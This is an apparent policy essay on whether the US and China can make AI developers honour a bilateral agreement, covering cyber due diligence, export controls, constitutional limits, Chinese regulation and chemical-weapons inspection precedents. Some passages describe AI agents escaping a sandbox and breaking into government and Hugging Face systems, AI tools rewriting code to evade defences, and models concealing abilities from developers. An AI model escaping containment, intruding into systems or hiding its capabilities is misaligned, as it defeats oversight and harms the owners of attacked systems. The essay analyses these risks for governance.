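States could currently deny that international law requires them to answer for their companies. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Under a successor group's 2021 report, a state knows of such an act when it is aware of it or another party has notified it in good faith. According to UNIDIR, the 2021 report does not oblige states to monitor all activity on their networks. The UN OEWG, a working group open to all member states, again described the UN's cyber norms as "voluntary, non-binding" in its final report in 2025.

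Some governments think the law already goes further. Italy regards due diligence as an obligation that covers wrongful cyber activities by both state and non-state actors. But the United Kingdom said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a specific customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace.

Scholars are similarly divided. Dias and Coco (2022) argue in *Cyber due diligence in international law* that existing protective duties apply to new technology by default. The *Corfu Channel* rule was never limited to mines, so it is not obvious why states would have to adopt it again for computers. Sceptics reply that customary law depends on what states accept, and that states deliberately chose the word "voluntary". The first argument seems logically stronger to me, but the second may better predict what an accused government would say.

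The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. It took up due diligence as a separate topic in May 2025, and the United Nations' *Analytical Guide to the Work of the International Law Commission* (2026) still lists it as work in progress. Oyarzábal told his colleagues in July 2026 that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right, and that they had not yet worked out how the duties of states relate to those of private actors.

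### An intrusion that no official ordered

Suppose a US developer is testing AI agents in an environment it believes is sealed. The agents get out and enter a Chinese provincial government's database. No US official ordered the test or knew about it.

If a private developer's AI agents broke into Chinese systems, Chinese officials would first have to find out whose agents they were. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) recounts that when the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that autonomous agents had broken into its systems, nobody had yet identified the attacker. The Lieber Institute's workshop report, *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*, warns that AI tools can rewrite their own code to get past defences, which makes an operation harder to detect. Until the developer came forward, China might reasonably suspect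 a US intelligence agency.

**The United States is probably not responsible for the intrusion itself.** The developer was not exercising public authority (Article 5), and no official instructed it or controlled the test (Article 8). Unless the government later adopted the intrusion as its own (Article 11), China could not attribute it to the United States. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* reaches the same conclusion about AI agents in general. The answer would change if the agents had been working for the government. A later Just Security article describes that use of AI as more dangerous than the 2026 incidents because it could lead to escalation between states.

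*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, from Balsillie Papers, argues that there is a deeper problem because attribution and due diligence both depend on identifiable human intent. This seems overstated. The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of intent, and due diligence concerns what officials knew and did, not the intent behind the software's actions.

If due diligence is binding, what the United States should have done beforehand depends on what officials knew or should have known. Just Security notes that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while agents may behave unpredictably. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) likewise treats foreseeability as part of legal causation, the question of whether conduct and harm are closely enough connected to justify responsibility. But officials can foresee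 that agents may escape from a test without predicting which database an agent will enter. After OpenAI's public admissions in 2026, the US government would struggle to call that risk unforeseeable.

National statements on cyber law give only partial guidance on precautions. Under one statement in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of government positions, a state should act when it knows of an identifiable risk that someone *intends* to carry out harmful cyber activities. An AI agent's accidental escape from a test environment might fall outside that wording. Another statement there lists cybercrime laws, an emergency response team and national contact points as examples of diligence. The United States has all of these, but none of them would prevent such an escape. A stringent standard would more plausibly require rules on isolating risky tests, prompt reporting of escapes and some inspection.

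One technical precaution, proposed in *Treaty-Following AI*, is to build agents that obey the treaties their states have signed. The proposal mainly covers agents that states deploy, so a government would have to extend it to private developers. The precaution would also have to work on an agent that had already ignored the limits of its test.

If the developer had rented servers in a third country, that country might also owe China a duty of due diligence, although the United States would have more power over the company. Oyarzábal notes that a strictly territorial idea of this duty fits cyberspace poorly.

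**What does the United States owe afterwards?** Once China notifies it in good faith, the United States can no longer say it doesn't know about the activity. Under the UN norm, it should then take feasible steps to investigate and stop the activity, which here would mean making the developer shut down the agents and keep the logs. If the United States had also breached a binding duty, the 2001 articles would require it to end the breach and make full reparation for the injury.

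China might still receive no money. In the Bosnian case of 2007, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that proper efforts would have averted the killings. China would similarly have to show that better US rules would have contained the agents. The United States would also have to consent to the case, because neither country accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

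The law would probably matter more in calls between the two governments than in court. A call through the incident channel would count as notice, after which the United States would have to act or explain why it had not. US officials might hesitate to volunteer information about an escape if they feared that China would treat it as a confession. The two governments could reduce that fear by stating in the channel's rules that reporting an incident does not mean accepting responsibility for it.

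## Can Washington and Beijing make their developers comply?

Neither the United States nor China has much national implementation for AI, meaning the domestic laws and agencies a state uses to make people and companies obey an international agreement. Both governments can stop a company from releasing a model, and the US government did so in June 2026. Neither has a law designed to stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it in-house, although Chinese officials could probably prevent this without one.

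### Export controls and the June order

The US Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so the rules can apply to a company's own non-citizen engineers. Officials can impose a licence requirement without publishing a regulation, by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter that lists the transactions covered. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

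On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an order addressed to Anthropic that led the company to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used it could have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

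Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Commerce had not used either provision in this way before. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The rule on military intelligence concerns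 particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

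A rival government could be somewhat reassured that one letter from US officials got two of the world's most capable models off the market the same day, and that Anthropic obeyed before negotiating. But export law covers only what foreigners receive. It would not have stopped Anthropic's American engineers from using Mythos in-house or training a stronger successor. If the United States promised China that no company would train a model above a certain size, a letter like Lutnick's could not enforce that promise.

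### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government more control over companies. Section 101 lets the president make a company accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and fill them ahead of its other orders. He can also direct how industry allocates materials, services and facilities. Section 705 lets the government demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect records and premises.

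In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Congress wrote the Act to increase industrial output, so a president who used it to slow an industry down would have a weaker legal case. If the president tried to allocate data-centre capacity away from a training run, the developer would argue in court that this does nothing to promote national defence, and might win.

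The power to demand information is more useful for diplomacy, because a government that has promised to report on its companies must first find out what they are doing. But under section 705, information that a company submits in confidence stays confidential unless the president finds that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. US officials would need that finding, or the company's consent, before they could show test results to Chinese counterparts. Congress must also keep renewing both sections, so a promise that relied on them alone could lapse.

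### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

Trump has preferred to ask developers to cooperate. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI because, as PBS reported, he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Early government access is voluntary under the order,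 although Fried's Hudson Institute report describes it as a requirement. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify.

Officials finished the detailed framework around August 1 and decided not to publish it. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies only to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state of the art." Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the names of the trusted partners.

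Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the documents on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products without legal authority. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. According to the government's index, as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), most of the records are messages to AI companies about which partners have clearance to use a covered model before its release.

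Those messages make the word "voluntary" hard to take at face value. So does OpenAI's decision in late June, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls the result a secret "de facto licensing system". That seems about right, except that an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and an appeals process. A system that depends on pressure can work well while the president cares about it, but Chinese officials cannot read its terms and have no reason to expect the next president to keep it.

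### The Pentagon and Anthropic in court

The courts have given conflicting rulings on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, partly because the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk under two different statutes.

One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled in August that the Pentagon had used it unlawfully. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. It covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology's operation, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan account that is useful on the statutes.

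On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under this broader law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but read the statute as applying to what a supplier does, regardless of why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies may still buy Claude.

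Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They pointed out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the label four days before he issued the formal determination, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

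Even a final victory for the Pentagon would confirm only that it has power over purchasing. Chinese officials may also notice that the Pentagon punished Anthropic over the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons nine months before Bessent announced that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

### What the Constitution allows

A president who promised China a pause in AI development could not simply order one. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could pass a law to carry out an AI agreement, but the law would have to respect several other limits.

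**Inspectors usually need a warrant if a company refuses entry.** In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the working area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner turned him away because he had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court sided with the owner, holding that the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. But it also held that an inspector could get a warrant without evidence of a violation, by showing that officials had chosen the business under a neutral plan. Congress could therefore require annual inspections of every large AI data centre, as long as inspectors had to get a warrant from a judge when a company objected. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, but AI has no comparable history of regulation.

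**The US government may have to compensate developers for property it takes or trade secrets it reveals.** The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals data it promised to keep confidential. If officials revealed a developer's training methods to Chinese inspectors, the government could owe that developer an enormous sum.

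A temporary pause would probably cost the government less. In a 2002 case from Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking, and that judges should weigh the circumstances. An AI developer would no doubt reply that AI chips, unlike land, lose value over 32 months.

**A treaty may not expand Congress's powers as far as its drafters hope.** Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged her under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed her conviction because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered such a local crime. The majority did not decide whether a treaty lets Congress regulate matters that the Constitution otherwise leaves to the states.

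This is less of an obstacle for AI than it looks, because frontier developers sell across state and national borders, and Congress can regulate that commerce without a treaty. After *Bond*, Congress should state exactly which companies and activities an AI law covers. The Constitution seems to allow most of what a US negotiator might want to promise, but Congress has not passed the law that would make it enforceable.

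### The states have gone further than Congress

Several states have passed laws for frontier developers while Congress has hesitated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and requires independent audits from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress.

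US negotiators could cite these state laws as evidence that their companies face binding rules. Citing them would be awkward, because Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulation (Ropes & Gray, 2026). A bipartisan draft bill would also temporarily override some of the laws (Pillsbury, 2026). Federal negotiators couldn't promise that California would keep or enforce its law, and California couldn't make that promise to China itself, because the Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

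### Registration and party influence in China

China has something closer to a release licence. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The company submits its own test results to a provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and officials also test the model themselves. A 2024 technical standard set a minimum of 2,000 questions for each company's test bank and a pass rate of 90 percent for sampled answers.

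The process mostly guards against political speech. Companies must uphold "core socialist values" and block content that incites subversion or damages the national image (Wang, 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*). A regulator that is good at enforcing these rules may not be able to judge whether an AI agent would escape from a test environment. The measures also exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a lab could train a dangerous model and use it in-house without registering it, much as in the United States.

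The Chinese Communist Party and the state have other ways to influence a company. Chinese company law requires firms to support party organisations, and a firm with three or more party members is supposed to have one. State-backed funds have bought stakes of about 1 percent, known as golden shares, in units of several internet companies. One of these stakes, in a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, came with a board seat. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work.

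Regulators can also act suddenly. In November 2020 they stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public. If officials told Moonshot AI to delay a model, the company would probably comply, and it seems very unlikely that a Chinese court would require the officials to show a legal basis for the order.

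Chinese labs are more independent than Western descriptions of them as arms of the state suggest. The leading labs are private or publicly traded companies that compete for customers, engineers and scarce chips, and each gains attention by releasing a strong model before the others. City governments support their local labs and would rather not see them held back. National leaders also want economic growth from AI, and they eased their earlier campaign against internet companies after it wiped out much of the industry's market value.

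Governments will find it harder to know what their developers have built than to give them orders. A party secretary inside a Chinese lab can pass on an instruction, but may not know whether the latest training run has produced a model that conceals its abilities. The Center for American Progress thinks the party believes it has its own labs under control and worries more about a US lab releasing something under pressure from investors. If so, the party may be overconfident. Like US officials, Chinese officials depend on developers to report technical information honestly, and a developer has good reason to hide bad news from a regulator that can ruin it.

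### Nobody can recall published weights

Governments can enforce some rules only before a model is released. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, can run the model on their own machines with free software, so the developer can't shut it off. A government can order the developer to take down the original download, but it can't find every copy, and many of the people who have one live in other countries. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

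Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable and Mythos on the day of the June order because customers reached both models only over the internet. Moonshot AI could not have done the same with Kimi K3 because it had published the model's weights in July. Officials could still have slowed the spread of Kimi K3 by pressing cloud companies to drop it, since the largest open models need expensive servers. That would have inconvenienced a small business much more than a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

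Wang describes a developer in Uganda who built a local-language chatbot by retraining Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated some of the Chinese government's preferred narratives. Companies abroad have tried to remove similar political bias from a DeepSeek model, sometimes without success. Chinese censorship can thus affect a model's output even after export, but the censors can't control what developers abroad do with the model, including whether they try to remove its safety training.

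The US framework disclaims any intention to restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open models but held back after US technology companies objected. A US law against publishing dangerous weights would also face a free speech challenge. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer would argue that it protects weights too.

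Open weights would make a promise harder for China to keep than for the United States, because China has made open models central to its AI strategy, while most leading US labs keep their best models closed. China's registration requirement applies to services for the public in China and does not clearly cover model weights that a lab posts for anyone in the world to download. To keep a promise that no Chinese lab would release a dangerous open-weight model, Beijing would have to check every open-weight model before publication and sometimes block a release that served its own strategy.

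### Beijing's demand that Washington go first

China raised the question of enforcement before the September talks. On August 30 Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, attacked Anthropic as a company people associate with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". The account often signals official thinking, according to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. The account set two conditions for substantive talks. All participants should jointly distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules were "equally effective against its own companies".

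As proof, before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks, the United States should investigate its own companies, make them disclose the purpose, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and have third parties audit those mechanisms.

The Center for American Progress replied in September that the United States had already met most of the second condition. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Illinois would require audits, and lawsuits would probably force the White House to publish its framework. The Center also said that Washington had restricted US models but not Chinese open models.

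The reply is strongest on investigations, where the evidence for it has since improved. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel documents and testimony from executives.

The audit requirement cited in the reply does not begin until 2028. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. However, no regulator can penalise them if they don't.

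The reply is weakest on disclosure, where it may answer a different demand from the one made. Yuyuan Tantian had complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without consent. Yuyuan Tantian therefore probably used "identification mechanisms" to mean the tools companies use to recognise their users, not the White House framework. The framework also remains secret, since the government withheld every page in October.

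China's demand is reasonable in principle, because no government should accept limits that the other side's companies can ignore. But it is one-sided, because the post included no offer to open DeepSeek or Moonshot to outside auditors. US officials could fairly ask both countries to provide proof at the same time.

### Whose promise is more credible?

Whether Washington and Beijing can make their developers comply depends on what the two governments promise. The United States has better evidence that it could keep a promise to delay the release of a closed model. It held back two Anthropic models against the company's wishes and got OpenAI to limit a third. China has published no comparable order against one of its frontier labs. Its registration system shows that it can keep a model from the public, but the known tests mainly concern political content, where the party's own interests are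 at stake. Outsiders have not seen whether China would delay a popular model because of a danger to foreigners.

Xi could impose a limit on training more easily than Trump could. He would not need a new statute, a court's approval or a friendly majority in the legislature, and he faces no term limit. Trump would need Congress for anything durable, and his policy on Anthropic's models changed twice in three weeks. But the same power would let Xi lift the limit without telling anyone, and US officials might never hear of a private instruction to a Chinese lab. Chinese officials can more easily follow what happens in the US, because Anthropic can sue its government and they can read the filings. They learned the terms of the June order from lawyers and reporters within weeks.

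The US promise therefore deserves somewhat more trust than China's for now, but only for closed models that a company is about to release. Neither government has shown that it would notice a breach by its own developers during in-house training, or stop it. The United States can't make its promise much more credible without an act of Congress. China could strengthen its own more quickly by holding back a popular open-weight model for safety reasons, publishing those reasons, and letting foreign experts examine them.

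## What happened when earlier arms control had to reach private industry?

Few arms control treaties have let foreign inspectors into privately run factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let Soviet teams inspect two contractor-run US missile plants, in Maryland and Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention went much further by opening ordinary civilian plants around the world to inspection. The companies that owned many of those plants helped write the rules.

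Other industries were less helpful. Drug companies resisted routine inspections meant to enforce the ban on biological weapons, and US shipbuilders paid a lobbyist to oppose limits on navies. Nuclear power companies accepted inspectors, but the government had controlled their fuel from the start.

### How chemical companies came to support a ban

Some US chemical companies made poison gas during the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use in war. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the industry changed its mind during the Vietnam War, when the public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image.

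In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, backed a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected to get a better treaty by helping to write it, and knew that opposing one would look bad. The association later set up a group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met US officials regularly to discuss the negotiations in Geneva.

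The industry's reputation suffered again in 1989 over a chemical plant at Rabta in Libya, which Western governments believed was making poison gas. A West German company, Imhausen, had helped build it. The organisers of a Brussels conference, whose papers were published as Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991), saw the affair as a sign of how far chemical weapons were spreading and called for export controls.

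That September the Australian government invited diplomats and chemical companies to a joint conference in Canberra. Nearly 70 governments came, along with representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. In his *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, Canberra*, Prime Minister Bob Hawke (1989) told the companies that they had "nothing to fear, and much to gain". He argued that credible inspections would let them trade freely in chemicals that also had military uses, and that honest traders would remain under suspicion without such inspections.

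Hawke could cite trial inspections that Australia had already conducted at chemical plants. CBW Events, an archive on chemical and biological weapons, lists a paper that Australia gave the Geneva negotiators in June 1986 about one of these inspections. Before anyone had to sign a treaty, such trials let officials and plant managers find out what an inspector needed to see.

Chemical companies had previously disagreed about inspections, mainly because they feared exposing their industrial secrets. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that US, European, Japanese and Australian industries had spent months privately negotiating a joint statement. The last difficulty was winning over developing countries, which worried that a ban would hold back their economies. The companies pledged to help governments achieve a ban, including the destruction of all existing stockpiles.

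After Canberra, industry representatives met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. In June 1991 they asked for more inspections. The draft treaty focused on plants that made certain dual-use chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries. The US association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Each plant would have only a small chance of a visit, and competitors elsewhere would share the burden.

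The US government liked this idea at first, but pressed for a narrower rule when it realised that international inspectors might gain routine access to sensitive military sites. Some developing countries did the same to protect their young chemical industries. The negotiators expanded the inspections, but by less than the companies had wanted.

### Inspecting a plant without taking its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on April 29, 1997. It could not ban every chemical with a military use, because some also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard agent in one step. Companies may still make such chemicals, but they must declare production above set thresholds and admit inspectors above a second, usually higher, set of thresholds.

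The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers the weapons themselves and their last-stage ingredients, which have little or no commercial use. Reporting for these starts at 100 grams a year. The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's summary of the rules for chemicals that companies make in larger amounts.

| Chemicals | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Notice | Length of visit |
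|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: possible weapons and key ingredients | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: older weapons and other ingredients, widely used in industry | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

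These thresholds kept the burden on most companies light. William Reinsch, a senior Commerce Department official, testified at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, recorded in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), that he expected about 2,000 US plant sites to file declarations. More than 90 percent of them made only unlisted organic chemicals and could use a three-page form giving their location and approximate output. He estimated that about 40 US commercial sites a year would receive a routine inspection.

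A witness from Dixie Chemical, a small manufacturer, told the senators he worried that a visitor who saw how the company arranged its production line, or at what temperature it ran a reaction, might be able to copy the process. Reinsch's answer was managed access, which lets a site hide trade or military secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. At Dixie Chemical, inspectors would need to know whether the plant was making a Schedule 1 weapon, and they can usually determine that without knowing the temperature of every reaction.

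Commerce officials would visit the company beforehand and ask what it did not want outsiders to see. They would then negotiate a facility agreement with the inspectorate on where inspectors could go and what they could examine. Staff could cover sensitive equipment and refuse questions unrelated to a possible violation. The convention also has a confidentiality annex, which sets rules for how the inspectorate handles the information it collects and protects sensitive installations during a visit.

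Kathleen Bailey, who worked at a US national laboratory, doubted that any of this would stop a spy. She described a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant in which the team took samples outside the building. Analysis revealed classified ingredients and details of the manufacturing process. She added that an inspector could carry a sampling device disguised as a ballpoint pen. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures for escorts to control the official equipment, which was a fair answer but did not address hidden devices.

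Four years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had been less worried. It concluded that companies could protect most of their secrets if they prepared well, and that inspections might increase the threat only slightly because a determined competitor had many other ways to steal secrets.

The trade association agreed that the risk was tolerable. Its president, Frederick Webber, told the senators that protecting confidential business information had been the industry's top priority, and that companies had repeatedly tested the inspection and record-keeping rules at their own plants. Companies also had a trade reason to support ratification, because the convention restricts some chemical exports to countries outside it and some imports from them. If the Senate had rejected it, US allies that had joined would have had to impose controls on US companies. US chemical exports were worth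 more than $60 billion a year.

Opponents suspected a worse motive, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association might hope to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called similar charges "shameful" and pointed to the industry's support for US export controls. The Senate approved the convention later that month, 74 to 26.

Congress was more reluctant than the chemical companies to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, complained that legislators were trying to weaken the treaty's inspection provisions. The implementing law that Congress passed in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

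The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, completed its 3,000th inspection of a chemical industry site in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). It planned 241 inspections a year before the pandemic, cut the number during it, and planned only 200 for each of 2024 and 2025. If it kept roughly to those plans, the total is now well above 4,000. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) calls for a return to 241 a year.

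The inspectorate has also verified the destruction of every stockpile that governments declared. But Syria's former government hid much of its programme, and the inspectorate found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in several cases, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Inspections of declared commercial plants were unlikely to uncover a secret military programme. The convention has made it much harder to hide weapons production inside the ordinary chemical industry, without turning that industry against it.

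### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add one. Companies would have to declare plants capable of making biological weapons. Inspectors could investigate suspected violations and would also make routine visits to declared plants that were not under suspicion.

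The US pharmaceutical trade association supported declarations and investigations but opposed routine visits, which it thought would endanger trade secrets for too little benefit. Supporters of the protocol thought the visits were essential because a country was unlikely to declare a plant honestly if it knew nobody would check.

Drug companies did not oppose all arms control. In 1997 the same association and the main biotechnology association both supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Differences between chemistry and biology help to explain why they were less willing to accept arms control four years later.

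Quantities are more useful to chemical inspectors than to biological ones. A few grams of mustard agent are too little to fight a war with, so a plant that makes very little of a chemical is usually a minor worry. But a few grams of bacteria can grow into a large batch within days, so the quantity found during a visit is much less informative. To be equally confident, a biological inspector would need to know more about what the plant does. The company would also risk more, because a culture sample may contain the organism that makes its drug.

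Companies became even warier after Russian inspectors visited a Pfizer site in 1994 under a separate agreement on biological weapons, a visit that the State Department arranged and handled badly. They then pressed for generous managed-access provisions in the protocol, which would let staff keep inspectors away from anything commercially sensitive. Stronger restrictions would also make an inspection less likely to find anything.

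On July 25, 2001, the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the 218-page draft protocol. He argued that it would not help governments verify compliance and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives*, 2001). The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported that other delegations were shocked to learn that the United States was rejecting the whole idea of a binding protocol rather than seeking to amend the text. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, describes how the negotiations then broke down, which left the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors.

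Shortly after his formal statement, Mahley denied that drug companies had decided the matter, according to USINFO (2001), a US government news service. A negotiator would probably say this whether or not it was true, but there are reasons to believe him. He also cited national security, and the government had its own laboratories for research on defence against germ weapons. In the earlier chemical weapons talks, US officials had narrowed inspections to protect military sites while companies asked for wider ones.

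Industry's influence was less direct. By demanding managed access, companies helped to produce a weak inspection system, and US officials could then cite that weakness as a respectable reason to reject it. The US government is still mostly responsible, because it could have run trial inspections with companies, as Australia had done for chemicals, and proposed a better text. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a "huge mistake".

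### William Shearer goes to Geneva

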